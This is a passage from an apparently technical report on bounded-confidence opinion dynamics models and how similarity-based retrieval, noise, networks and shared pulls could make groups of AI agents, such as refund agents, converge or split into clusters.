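In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) concedes that his analysis with Krause two decades earlier suggested that behaviour changes smoothly as ε increases, when the changes are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", as Lorenz had described. In Hegselmann's most dramatic examples, groups reach consensus at one tolerance but not at a larger one.

Five agents are enough for this to happen. Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, uses starting positions of 0, 0.18, 0.36, 0.68 and 1 to illustrate another property of the model. Working through the HK rule for these positions gives the following end states:

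| Confidence bound ε | End state |
|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Five separate agents |
| 0.18 to just under 0.32 | Three clusters |
| 0.32 to just under 0.36 | Consensus |
| 0.36 to just under 0.375 | Two clusters |
| 0.375 or more | Consensus |

A to E denote the five agents, from lowest to highest. With ε at 0.33, C's average includes B and D but not A, so C moves from 0.36 to 0.41. D stays at 0.68, which is still within ε of C, and all five agents eventually agree on 0.43. With ε at 0.37, C's average also includes A, so C moves down to 0.305. D is then 0.375 away, slightly more than ε, and the group splits into A, B and C at 0.22 and D and E at 0.76. With ε at 0.38, C and D are still within ε of each other after the first round, and the group agrees again. Raising ε from 0.33 to 0.37 split the group because it added an agent below C to C's average and none above.

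Hegselmann's method finds every value of ε at which the process changes. It first sets ε to the smallest distance between two neighbours, which is 0.18 in the example, and runs the process. The next value is the smallest distance, in any round, between two agents who did not hear each other, because any smaller increase in ε would leave every agent listening to the same others as before. The method repeats these steps to find the remaining values. According to Molignini, Hegselmann did this for several regular starting patterns with up to 50 agents and found many cases in which the number of clusters rose as ε increased.

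Hegselmann was almost certain that the list is always finite, but had not proved it. Molignini argues that it is finite because the values keep increasing but cannot exceed 1. That alone is not enough, since the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on also keeps increasing below 1 and never ends. Kurz's proof is sufficient because the number of rounds has an upper limit and each round allows only finitely many patterns of who hears whom.

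The method works only with exact fractions, because even a tiny rounding error can make it miss a value. The standard 64-bit format stores most decimals approximately, and it makes 0.68 slightly too high and 0.36 slightly too low. With ε set to exactly 0.32, a program using this format therefore treats C and D as out of reach and ends with two clusters, at 0.18 and 0.84, when the correct result is consensus.

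Rounding errors also affected earlier work. Lorenz's 2006 diagram for 1,001 agents is lopsided in places, which is impossible when the starting positions are symmetrical. He attributed this to the sensitivity of the calculation and expected a new implementation to change only details. Hegselmann's exact calculations support him on the main point, because consensus still breaks down at larger tolerances without rounding errors.

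### How much depends on evenly spread starting positions

Lorenz observed in 2007 that nearly every study had started from positions spread evenly over the scale, and that it remained to be worked out which clusters other starting patterns lead to. The critical values can be very different for other patterns. Suppose half the agents start between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1. Both diagrams predict consensus at a tolerance of 0.55, but the two halves can never merge in either model because the gap between them is 0.6 wide.

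The critical values of ε are also proportional to the distance between the lowest and highest starting positions. If refund agents start evenly spread between 0.4 and 0.6, that distance is 0.2, and the HK limit falls from 0.19 to 0.038. Agents that start close together would split only if they ignored others whose positions were very slightly different from their own.

Values often have several dimensions, and the tolerance needed for consensus then depends on how those dimensions are related. Lorenz reports that adding issues raises this tolerance if each issue can independently take any value between 0 and 1, but lowers it, though not to zero, if the issues are shares of a fixed budget. His explanation is partly that the space of possible positions grows faster than the region within an agent's tolerance when issues are independent, and more slowly under a fixed budget.

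To predict the outcome for a real group, researchers would first have to establish that its members average nearby positions and ignore distant ones, then measure their starting positions and tolerance. Small measurement errors can greatly change the predicted number of clusters. Kurz considers four agents at 2, 3, 4 and 5, where each position could be off by up to 0.1 and the tolerance ε is between 0.9 and 1.1. Depending on the exact values, the agents can form anywhere from one to four clusters. He notes that predictions improve when the measurements are more precise or the group is larger.

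## Simulations with unequal agents, noise, networks and a common pull

The diagrams in the previous section describe agents who all have the same tolerance, change their positions only by averaging, and can reach everyone else. Few real populations are like that. Some departures from these assumptions help clusters last and others break them up. Researchers usually study them by changing one assumption at a time.

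### A few tolerant agents can unite the rest

In the DW model, a tolerance of 0.2 produces two large clusters and a tolerance of 0.4 produces consensus. Weisbuch and colleagues gave 192 agents a tolerance of 0.2 and eight agents a tolerance of 0.4. Lorenz reports in his 2007 survey that this population first formed two large clusters but eventually reached consensus.

An example shows how so few agents can do this. Two clusters of agents with a tolerance of 0.2 sit at 0.32 and 0.68, and one agent with a tolerance of 0.4 belongs to the lower cluster. When it meets an agent from the upper cluster, the difference is 0.36, so it moves halfway, to 0.50, while the other agent, with its smaller tolerance, stays at 0.68. The tolerant agent is now 0.18 from the upper cluster, so when it meets another agent there, both move to 0.59. It keeps travelling between the clusters and draws their members inwards.

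Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, found that a mix of agents with two different tolerances can reach consensus even if both tolerances are too low to produce it alone. In the DW model, he gave half of 1,000 agents a tolerance of 0.11 and the other half 0.22, and they ended in one large cluster, apart from a few agents near the ends of the scale. From the same starting positions, the agents formed four large clusters when all had a tolerance of 0.11 and two when all had 0.22. In the HK model, 150 agents at 0.11 and 150 at 0.19 also reached consensus, but 300 agents with either tolerance alone did not.

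Both kinds of agent are necessary. The less tolerant ones maintain a small cluster in the centre, whereas more tolerant agents there would already have joined one of the big clusters on either side. The more tolerant ones then slowly pull the outer clusters towards the central one.

Lorenz then computed the outcome for many pairs of tolerances between 0.05 and 0.35, with half the population at each tolerance. Consensus was common even where neither tolerance was high enough to produce it on its own. In the DW model, consensus could take very long, and some populations whose two tolerances were very different had not settled after 45,000 steps. Unequal tolerance therefore makes lasting clusters less likely, although Lorenz attributes much of the effect to his symmetrical starting positions.

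### Intolerant agents influence where the group ends up

When one agent listens and the other does not, only one of them moves, so the average of the group changes. In the example above, the first meeting raises the pair's average from 0.50 to 0.59. Tolerant agents move towards intolerant ones more often than the reverse, which can shift a whole population away from the middle.

Lorenz repeated his run with tolerances of 0.11 and 0.22, using the same starting positions but a different random order of meetings. This time the agents formed two large clusters, and both drifted towards 0 because each was in contact with a small group of less tolerant agents just below it. This arrangement arose by chance from an even spread, without Lorenz placing any intolerant agents at the ends of the scale. In another calculation, with tolerances of 0.15 and 0.3 and slightly uneven starting positions, the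 population's average rose from 0.491 to 0.696.

He also ran the HK model with 45 agents at a tolerance of 0.1 and five at 0.3. In one run, all fifty agreed on an extreme position, at the opposite end from where the five tolerant agents had started. In another run, with the same starting positions but a different five tolerant agents, the intolerant agents formed two clusters. The tolerant ones got stuck between them, influenced by both clusters without influencing either.

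Unequal tolerance could therefore also explain a steady drift among AI agents. If some refund agents search widely for notes and others read only notes very close to their own, the group may become stricter or more lenient even if the agents have no shared tendency in that direction.

An agent that never moves has even more influence. Suppose one agent stays at 0 and a hundred HK agents start at 0.2 with a tolerance of 0.3. Their average includes the fixed agent, so they move about 1 percent closer to 0 in every round. After 70 rounds they have covered half the distance, and they keep approaching 0. If fifty start at 0.2 and fifty at 0.8, with a second fixed agent at 1, the two groups drift to opposite ends of the scale. With a tolerance of 1, all hundred include both fixed agents in their averages and gather at 0.5.

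Lorenz's survey describes simulations of this kind, in which a few very intolerant agents start at the two ends and tolerant agents start in between. Stable clusters always formed at the ends. Depending on their tolerance, the agents in between formed a central cluster, split between the two ends or all drifted to the same end. Fixed extremists therefore make lasting clusters more likely, unless everyone else is tolerant enough to take both ends into account. An AI agent would act like a fixed extremist if its instructions prescribed one policy and its memory never changed that policy.

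Some models include agents who move away from those they disagree with. *Opinion dynamics: models, extensions and external effects* (Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues, 2016) describes a variant of the DW model in which such agents pushed the clusters further apart and the population took longer to settle.

### Noise stops clusters from being permanent

In the basic models, an agent changes its position only in response to others. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an AI agent may also decide a case differently without being influenced by other agents. Researchers call random changes of position noise and add it to the basic models in two ways.

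In some models, an agent occasionally jumps to a random position on the scale. According to Sîrbu and colleagues, clusters still form in the DW model if jumps are rare, but their members spread out slightly around a shared position. The population also sometimes switches from one arrangement of clusters to another. If jumps are frequent, no clusters form.

Rare jumps can unite two clusters because an agent that lands between them acts like the newcomer described earlier. If the clusters are too far apart for one agent to unite, they merge only if several agents land between them at about the same time and form a chain.

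The level of noise at which clusters dissolve can be estimated from the equation that Lorenz gives for the density of agents in the DW model. Suppose a share m of all steps are random jumps by one agent, and the rest are meetings between two agents who compromise halfway. Agents start out evenly spread, except for a slight ripple that makes some positions a little more crowded than others. Meetings make the ripple grow, while jumps flatten it. The ripple that grows fastest has its peaks about 2.25ε apart, and its growth rate is

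λ ≈ 1.15ε(1 − m) − m

where one unit of time contains as many steps as there are agents. Clusters form only if λ is positive. With ε at 0.1, this requires m to be below about 0.10, and with ε at 0.2, below about 0.19. So with a tolerance of 0.1, roughly one step in ten has to be a random jump to prevent clusters from forming. The estimate ignores the ends of the scale.

Other models limit the size of agents' random changes in position. Sîrbu and colleagues report that small changes favour consensus, in a single cluster whose centre keeps wandering, while larger changes produce several fluctuating clusters.

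Wandering clusters can eventually meet, but this may take a very long time. Suppose each agent in a cluster of 100 HK agents shifts at random by about 0.01 every round. Most of these shifts cancel out, so the cluster's centre moves by only about 0.001 per round and needs on the order of 10,000 rounds to wander 0.1. A cluster of 10,000 agents needs about a million rounds. A little noise makes a permanent split less likely in principle, but two large clusters may still stay apart for as long as anyone runs the agents.

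### Few contacts raise the tolerance needed for agreement

In a network model, two agents can influence each other only if they are linked and hold similar positions. Lorenz's survey covers simulations on several kinds of fixed network, including grids, randomly linked networks and networks in which a few agents have very many links.

In simulations of the HK model, when the average number of links per agent grew in proportion to the population, consensus required a tolerance of roughly 0.2, as it does without a network. When each agent had a limited number of contacts however large the population became, the threshold rose to roughly 0.5.

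Much of the difference arises because sparse networks remove many of the agents who would otherwise have linked the two sides, which makes lasting clusters more likely. With positions spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.2, an agent in the middle can listen to 40 percent of the population. If it has only four randomly chosen contacts, the probability that all four are too far away is 0.6⁴, or 13 percent. For an agent at the end of the scale, which can listen to only 20 percent, the probability is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. With a hundred contacts, almost every agent has someone to listen to.

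The DW model reaches full consensus on large networks whenever tolerance exceeds 0.5. Lorenz notes that this was later proved. The threshold is the same without a network. At lower tolerances, simulations on one type of network suggested that the number of final clusters grows with the number of agents.

According to Lorenz, whoever decides which agents meet and when can also bring about or prevent consensus over a wide range of tolerances. Agents can make consensus more likely by looking for partners on alternate sides of their own position, or by continuing to look in the same direction after a successful meeting. For AI agents, the software that schedules conversations could bring about or prevent consensus without anyone intending it.

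### Independent issues divide, a shared budget unites

As the previous section noted, additional issues make consensus harder if the issues are independent and easier if they are shares of a fixed budget. The distances between agents help to explain why. For two agents with random positions, the typical straight-line distance (the root mean square) changes as follows:

| Number of issues | Independent issues, each from 0 to 1 | Shares of one budget |
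|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 1.15 | 0.44 |

If refund agents can differ separately on leniency, speed and tone, those issues are independent. If the agents only have to divide a fixed sum among customers, shops and couriers, the issues are linked, because more for one group leaves less for the others.

The benefit of a shared budget has limits. Lorenz reports that in simulations with up to eight items, adding more items eventually made little difference. Sîrbu and colleagues add that as the number of items increased, the largest cluster grew, but so did the number of small separate clusters.

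### Opinions tied to beliefs or actions

Two models published in 2026 give each agent something besides an opinion. In *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe, 2026), agents also hold beliefs, such as "if the city builds a tram line, traffic jams will decrease". An agent's opinion is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the agent favours the tram line. An agent listens to a contact only if the two are close enough in both opinion and belief, and it sometimes swaps a contact it disagrees with for a random new one.

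The simulations used 100 agents with four contacts each on average. Kataoka and colleagues counted a group as an echo chamber if its members agreed almost exactly, had at least half their links within the group, and had not moved further apart since the group formed. They compared four conditions, averaging over a range of tolerances:

| What agents exchange | Opinion echo chambers (share of agents in them) | Belief echo chambers (share of agents in them) |
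|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | 1.71 (97.2%) | not applicable |
| Beliefs only | not applicable | 1.91 (70.9%) |
| Both | 2.59 (85.7%) | 2.41 (67.0%) |
| Both, and agents keep them consistent | 1.97 (19.3%) | 2.85 (69.5%) |

Exchanging both opinions and beliefs produced more echo chambers than exchanging either alone, as one would expect when contacts have to pass two tests. Making agents keep their opinions and beliefs consistent produced even more belief echo chambers but fewer opinion echo chambers. An earlier version of the paper reported an increase in both, but Kataoka and colleagues found an error in their analysis code and corrected the figures.

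All agents in this model have the same fixed values, which rank the possible outcomes for the city. The groups that formed were therefore not value clusters, even when their opinions differed. Agents with the same values can still disagree about what is true, and therefore about what to do.

*On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (Song, Fontan and colleagues, 2026) separates private opinions from public actions. Each agent averages its own opinion with the actions of others that lie within ε of that opinion. Its next action is a weighted average of its new opinion, with weight φ, and the whole group's average action, with weight 1 − φ. In simulations with ten agents and φ at 0.5, everyone agreed when ε was 0.3, but the group split when ε was 0.05. In the split, three agents kept their opinions because no other agent's action was within ε of them,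 and the rest ended up within the range spanned by those three opinions. The proof that the process always settles in one of these two ways assumes that the pattern of influence eventually stops changing.

In this model, the average action reaches every agent without passing through the filter, and it can close gaps that would be permanent in the HK model. Suppose two large, equal groups hold opinions of 0.3 and 0.7, with φ at 0.5 and ε at 0.15. The average action is 0.5, so the lower group acts at 0.4. This is within ε of its members' opinions, so they respond to one another's actions and their opinions move to about 0.4. Their next actions are at about 0.45, and the process continues until both groups reach 0.5. If ε is 0.05, even the actions of an agent's own group are too far from its opinion to influence it, so no opinion changes.

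If φ is 0, all agents act alike after one step, but any agent whose opinion is more than ε from that common action never changes its opinion. Someone who observed only the agents' actions would find no clusters.

### A common pull brings separated clusters together

The shared training of agents on one language model may, as noted earlier, pull them all towards one position. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, studied the same kind of influence for a different purpose. They wanted to know when a group would find the truth if only some of its members looked for it, while all of them exchanged opinions. *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017) gives their rule as

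xᵢ(t+1) = αᵢT + (1 − αᵢ) · (average of all positions within ε of xᵢ(t))

Here T is the truth, a fixed position, and αᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly T attracts agent i. When αᵢ is 0, the agent follows the ordinary HK rule. The mathematics does not require T to be true. For AI agents, T could be whatever position their shared training favours. Later sections cover experiments that measure such biases.

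If every agent is pulled at least slightly towards the same T, all agents end up at T, however small their tolerance. To see why when all agents have the same α, let D be the distance from T to the furthest agent. Every local average also lies within D of T, so after one round no agent can be further from T than (1 − α)D. With α at 0.05, this maximum distance shrinks by at least 5 percent per round and halves within 14 rounds.

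Suppose two clusters sit at 0.3 and 0.7, ε is 0.1 and T is 0.5. Without a pull, the gap of 0.4 is permanent. With α at 0.05, it shrinks by 5 percent per round:

| Round | Lower cluster | Upper cluster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.380 | 0.620 | 0.239 |
| 20 | 0.428 | 0.572 | 0.143 |
| 27 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.1001 |
| 28 | 0.452 | 0.548 | 0.095 |

After 28 rounds the clusters are within the confidence bound of each other, and in the next round they merge. The gap would shrink at the same rate even if T were not between the clusters. With T at 0.9, both would move upwards, but the lower one would move more each round because it is further from T. With a weaker pull, α = 0.01, the clusters take 138 rounds to come within the bound.

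Even a slight shared tendency eventually overcomes any confidence bound if it acts in every round. This is a strong reason to doubt that agents running on one model would stay divided.

The result is weaker if some agents feel no pull, because those agents may not follow the others to T. Hegselmann and Krause conjectured that all the agents who feel the pull would still reach T, and Kurz and Rambau proved this in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014). *The Total s-Energy of a Multiagent System* (2010) extends the result to positions in any number of dimensions.

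A strong pull can leave more agents behind than a weak one. Suppose half the agents in a cluster at 0.7 are pulled towards 0.5, the other half are not, and ε is again 0.1. With α at 0.05, the first half moves to 0.69 in the first round. This is within ε of the others, so they follow, and eventually everyone reaches 0.5. With α at 0.6, the first half moves to 0.58. The gap of 0.12 is larger than ε, so the others stay at 0.7 forever.

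Replacing agents can help in such cases. Sîrbu and colleagues describe a related model in which only some scientists receive evidence from experiments. When few scientists received it, the rest were hard to convince even of a theory that the evidence supported, unless older scientists retired and newcomers with moderate opinions replaced them. Regularly restarting AI agents with fresh memories may have a similar effect.

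### Different pulls create clusters without a confidence bound

A pull unites agents only if it has the same target for all of them. Suppose two equal groups have different targets, 0.3 and 0.7, with α at 0.05 for everyone. Tolerance is unlimited, so all agents average over the whole population. Let m be that average. In the next round the groups are at

0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95m and 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95m

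The difference is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, whatever m is. The average approaches 0.5, so the groups settle at 0.49 and 0.51. They remain two clusters even though every agent listens to every other in every round. In general, the gap is α times the distance between the targets. With α at 0.5, the groups would settle at 0.4 and 0.6.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model also pulls each agent toward a target, in this case the agent's own starting position. Among AI agents, different targets could come from different instructions or different underlying models. Clusters can therefore form without any confidence bound, but they stay very close together if the pull is weak.

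A confidence bound can turn this slight difference into a large one. With ε at 0.1 and α at 0.05, groups that start together stay 0.02 apart because they continue to hear each other. If the same groups start at 0.3 and 0.7 under the same rules, each hears only its own members and stays at its own target, 0.4 away from the other.

An operator who found two such groups at 0.3 and 0.7 could test what keeps them apart by temporarily letting every agent read everything. If only the confidence bound separated them, they would merge in one round. If the groups had different targets and α were 0.05, the gap would fall to 0.02 and stay there, even after the bound of 0.1 returned. If α were 0.5, the gap would fall only to 0.2, and once the bound returned, the groups would lose contact and move back to 0.3 and 0.7.

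## Retrieval and filtering by similarity as a confidence bound

A language model's context holds a limited amount of text, so an AI agent with thousands of notes needs software to select a few. Such software often selects the notes most similar to what the agent is working on. How closely this resembles a confidence bound depends on how similarity is defined and on whether the software retrieves a fixed number of notes or every note above a similarity threshold.

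### How a note reaches an agent

Suppose a refund agent has to decide a case in which a customer reports a parcel missing. An embedding model first turns the description of the case into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model is a neural network that gives texts with related meanings similar vectors. The notes that agents wrote on earlier cases already have vectors. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) explains that retrieval systems usually process the search text and the stored texts separately, so they can prepare the stored vectors in advance.

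The software then scores each note, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software copies some of the high-scoring notes into the agent's context, and the model writes a decision. The software then saves that decision as a new note, which this agent and others can fetch later.

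Threshold retrieval fetches every note that scores above a set value, while top-k retrieval fetches the k highest-scoring notes, even if their scores are low.

In the HK and DW models, an agent's old position disappears when it moves, but a stored note keeps the position its author held when writing it. If an agent has saved five notes at its current position, a top-5 search may return only those five, which would keep the agent from moving. A threshold search would also return every other note above the threshold, so the agent's own notes would slow its movement without blocking it. An operator can avoid both effects by excluding an agent's own notes from its searches.

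### A similarity threshold sets a distance bound

If two vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos(u, v). A cosine threshold τ therefore admits exactly the notes within a distance of √(2 − 2τ):

| Cosine threshold τ | Largest angle | Equivalent distance bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60° | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.32 |

*Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) treats a recommender of this kind as an opinion model. Each user has a list of opinions between 0 and 1, and the system connects users whose lists are similar enough. If the system measures similarity by distance, the result is the HK model in several dimensions, so the opinions always stop changing eventually.

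They also limit the number of final clusters to the number of points that can fit in the space while all being further apart than the bound, which is a packing problem. On a single scale from 0 to 1 with a bound of 0.2, the limit is five. The limit rises steeply with the number of dimensions. With ten independent values and a bound of 0.9, the corners of the space alone provide 1,024 points that are at least 1 apart. Whether agents ever form that many clusters depends on where they start.

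For a cosine threshold, Chen and colleagues proved that the largest angle between any two users never grows. Groups therefore cannot end up at a wider angle than the one between the most distant users at the start, but this alone does not guarantee that opinions settle. Cosine similarity also ignores how strong opinions are. If one refund agent scores 0.2 on leniency and 0.1 on speed, and another scores 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is the same. Their cosine similarity is therefore 1, and they influence each other at any threshold, although they are 0.67 apart. The conversion in the table holds only for vectors of length 1.

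### Reading the nearest few has no distance bound

Six agents start at 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. In the HK model with a bound of 0.4, even the lowest and the highest are close enough to influence each other, so all six move to 0.50 in one round.

Now suppose each agent reads only the two agents nearest to it and averages their positions with its own. The agent at 0.40 reads the two below it, which are 0.05 and 0.10 away, because the next one up is 0.20 away. The lower three agents all move to 0.35, the upper three move to 0.65, and both groups stay there.

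The agents would split in the same way if all the gaps were ten times smaller. Agents starting at 0.480, 0.485, 0.490, 0.510, 0.515 and 0.520 settle at 0.485 and 0.515. Any HK bound of 0.04 or more would unite them, but top-k retrieval depends only on who is nearest, not on how near they are. The two groups no longer read each other, yet they differ by only three percentage points in the share of doubtful claims they grant. A permanent split in who reads whom therefore produces groups with noticeably different values only if the starting positions are far enough apart.

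Mathematicians call the HK kind of contact "metric" and the nearest-neighbour kind "topological". *Generalized solutions to opinion dynamics models with discontinuities* (2021) defines both and justifies the topological kind by the limited number of relationships a person can maintain. An AI agent is similarly limited by the length of its context.

Rossi and Frasca (2018), in *Asynchronous opinion dynamics on the k-nearest-neighbors graph*, studied a model in which one randomly chosen agent at a time moves to the average of the k nearest positions, normally including its own. They proved that a group of fewer than 2k agents reaches consensus with probability one. In the example, each agent averages its own position with two others, so k is 3 and the smallest group that can split has six agents. Groups of 2k or more may still agree, but this isn't guaranteed. For a hundred agents, the guarantee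 requires each agent to read at least fifty others.

In Rossi and Frasca's simulations with 20 agents and k = 5, the agents typically formed two groups of ten. Sometimes a few agents remained between the groups without uniting them. One of their examples, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has eleven agents at 0, two at 0.4, two at 0.6 and five at 1. Each agent at 0.4 averages its own opinion with those of the other agent at 0.4, the two at 0.6 and one at 0, so it stays at 0.4. The agents at 0.6 stay where they are for the same reason. Neither outer cluster moves, because each has at least five members, who average only with one another. In the HK model with a bound of 0.4, the agents in both outer clusters would include the nearest middle agents in their averages and move inwards.

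Top-k retrieval draws a lone, distant agent toward the others, whereas the HK model can leave it isolated. If three agents are at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 and a fourth is at 0.90, the fourth has to read two of the others and moves to 0.55, then to 0.42, and eventually joins them at 0.35. The other three never read the fourth, so it does not influence them.

A small cluster can disappear in the same way after losing a member. Suppose the six agents have settled at 0.35 and 0.65, and the operator retires one of the lower three. The remaining two must each read one agent from the upper cluster, so they move to 0.45, then to 0.52, and end at 0.65, while the upper cluster does not move. Under a distance bound of 0.2, no other agent would have moved after the retirement. Adding an agent does not move nearest-neighbour clusters, but it can merge HK clusters.

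Ceragioli, Frasca and Rossi (2020), in *Modeling limited attention in opinion dynamics by topological interactions*, analysed a version in which positions change continuously and k counts only the other agents. They found that a cluster is certain to survive small disturbances only if it has at most 2k + 1 members. If each agent reads two others, six agents who all agree on 0.50 can split after random changes as small as those in the second example. If later changes move the groups further apart, the retrieval rule does not bring them back together. In the HK model, by contrast, disturbances much smaller than ε disappear in the next round.

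Ceragioli and colleagues proved that positions settle for groups of up to 2k + 1 agents and for agents that read only one other agent. They relied on simulations for larger groups. *Stochastic Opinion Dynamics for Interest Prediction in Social Networks* (2021) includes a proof that, in a related model, averaging over the nearest neighbours stops in finite time if the model always breaks ties in a consistent order.

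### Recommenders that select similar opinions

Social media feeds often show users a fixed number of recommended posts, and users ignore some of what they see. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated this with 500 agents whose opinions range from −1 to 1. Each agent follows about 15 others and receives ten recommended posts per round, but only posts within 0.45 of its own opinion influence it. It sometimes unfollows an agent outside that bound and follows the author of a recommended post within it. The recommended posts are either random, from agents who share many contacts with the recipient, or the closest to the recipient's opinion.

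Recommending the closest opinions mostly changed the order of events. When agents changed their opinions and their contacts at comparable rates, the network tended to separate into like-minded groups before opinions had moved far apart. Agents in these runs dropped their dissenting contacts 32 percent earlier. In populations that eventually agreed, however, the recommender reduced temporary polarization. Zhao and colleagues calculated how strongly agents at each position are pulled up or down and got nearly identical results for all three recommenders.

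Reposting had more effect on the outcome. When the network separated first and agents posted only their own current opinions, the population almost always reached consensus. When agents could also repost what they had read, many such populations ended up divided. AI agents do something similar when they copy old notes into new ones. These results may depend on the confidence bound, which Zhao and colleagues did not vary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bound would be 0.225, only slightly above the tolerance below which evenly spread HK agents fail to reach consensus.

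Agents can also split without influencing one another, if they keep reading the nearest of several fixed texts. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) proves that if a recommender always shows each user the nearest creator, and creators never change their opinions, each user keeps seeing the same creator because the user never moves further from that creator. Suppose an archive contains two refund policies, at 0.2 and 0.8, and each agent reads only the nearer one. Agents that start below 0.5 will keep reading the first policy, and those that start above 0.5 will keep reading the second.

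The software can also give agents information from their own past. In a voter model, agents copy another agent's opinion instead of averaging, and any finite population without personalization eventually agrees. *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (2022) adds personalized information that draws each agent back to the opinion it has held most often. A large enough population then stays divided, however weak this influence is. By contrast, a weak pull common to all agents eventually unites clusters, as the previous section showed. An AI agent that repeatedly retrieves its own old notes resembles the agents in this voter model, although it does not simply copy opinions.

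### Embeddings follow topics more closely than stances

These models all measure similarity between positions, but an embedding model measures similarity between texts, and two texts can be close even when they express opposed positions.

Suppose each note's vector has length 1 and consists of a topic part and a stance part at right angles to each other. The stance part has length s and points one way for lenient notes and the opposite way for strict ones. Two opposed notes on the same topic then have a cosine similarity of 1 − 2s². If s is 0.2, their similarity is 0.92, which passes a threshold of 0.8. Two lenient notes on different topics, whose topic parts have a cosine similarity of 0.7, have a similarity of only 0.71 and fall below the threshold. The opposed notes would fall below it only if stance made up more than a tenth of each vector's squared length (s² > 0.1).

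Top-k retrieval could separate them with a much smaller s if hundreds of notes were about the same topic, because it only compares scores. But differences in wording and detail also affect the scores and may easily outweigh a small difference in stance.

Sparacino and colleagues measured how well embedding models distinguish stances. They gave each model a claim and an instruction, such as to find arguments attacking the claim, and checked which arguments the model ranked highest. Before any extra training, 39.7 percent of the arguments returned on one test set by Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models overall, concerned the right claim but took the wrong side. A search that ignored stance would be wrong about half the time if both sides had equally many arguments. Removing the word that stated the desired stance changed the similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average.

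A reranker, a second model that reads the search text and each result together, only slightly reduced the stance error, to 38.5 percent. Training the embedding model on pairs of opposed arguments about the same claim reduced it to 2 percent. But on another test set, the trained model's share of arguments with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent. When Sparacino and colleagues applied the untrained reranker to the trained model's results, the stance error rose to 35.3 percent.

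According to *CoDeR* (2026), searching by embeddings works well for matching topics but can fail when the result depends on negation or on which side a text takes. In a small test of negation reported in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most of the general-purpose embedding models failed to score a sentence as much more similar to its paraphrase than to a third sentence.

Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, needed separate tools for topic and stance when they prepared a simulation from political comments on Reddit. They used an embedding model to help sort the comments into 1,184 topics. To score comments on gun control and abortion from opposition to support, they trained another model on arguments that people had rated. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with people's ratings of 120 texts it had not seen. The simulated agents then chose their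 neighbours by these scores, which filter positions much better than an ordinary text search does.

Even a small share of opposed notes can reunite two groups. Suppose two equal groups are 0.4 apart, and each agent moves to the average of the notes it fetches. If a share p of those notes comes from the other group, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 2p. With p at 0.397, the gap falls to 0.08 after one round and to less than 0.02 after two. With p at 0.02, it halves in 17 rounds. These values of p are error rates from a search for arguments, not from the memories of working agents, and the calculation assumes that agents give opposed notes full weight. If agents discount such notes, the groups may stay apart.

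A value also differs from a stance on one claim because it affects many decisions. Two strict refund agents, one for furniture shops and one for concert tickets, may write notes with little shared vocabulary, so a text search is unlikely to match them and more likely to group agents by the kind of case they handle. If the furniture shops happen to have strict agents and the ticket sellers lenient ones, the resulting groups can look like value clusters formed by agents reading like-minded notes, even though the search matched the notes only by product.

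### Recency, importance, ratings and sources

Retrieval software can combine similarity with other scores. Suppose it adds a recency score from 0 to 1. A month-old note from an agent's own group has a similarity of 0.95 and a recency of 0.2, for a total of 1.15. A note written today by the other group has a similarity of 0.80 and a recency of 1, for a total of 1.80, so the agent reads the other group's note first. Scoring by recency therefore counteracts separation between the groups while both are still writing, and reduces the influence of an agent's own old notes.

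Scoring notes by importance can pull all agents toward the same position. If one note scores so high that every agent reads it in every round, along with nine similar notes, each agent's new position is one tenth that note and nine tenths the local average. This is the rule from the previous section with α = 0.1 and the important note as T. Two clusters 0.4 apart would come within 0.1 of each other after 14 rounds. Ratings have a similar effect if all agents see the same top-rated notes. If each group sees only its own members' favourites, the ratings give the two groups different targets and can keep them apart.

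A filter by source, such as a list of agents to follow, creates a network instead of a confidence bound. The lists determine which agents can hear each other, regardless of how close or far apart their positions are. If the lists stay fixed and the agents average what they read, the DeGroot results apply, and a connected group normally reaches consensus.

Retrieval also depends on the query. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, an agent's neighbours are the five agents whose current opinions are nearest to its original stance, not its current one. An AI agent would search this way if its software built queries from its fixed instructions. Moving towards another group would then not help the agent find more of that group's notes.

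Many agents do not search their memories by similarity. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, spent a month observing Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and several similar sites. Many agents there kept their memory in plain files: a selected long-term memory, daily logs, notes on tools, and "skill" files with procedures that other agents could install. One agent had built a vector search and reported that it reduced the text processed by 95 percent. This evidence comes from agents' posts about themselves and the researchers' own experience of running agents, so it does not show how common each design is. Installing a skill file also copies a procedure from one agent to another in one step, without any averaging between the two.

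### Positions in memory and positions in weights

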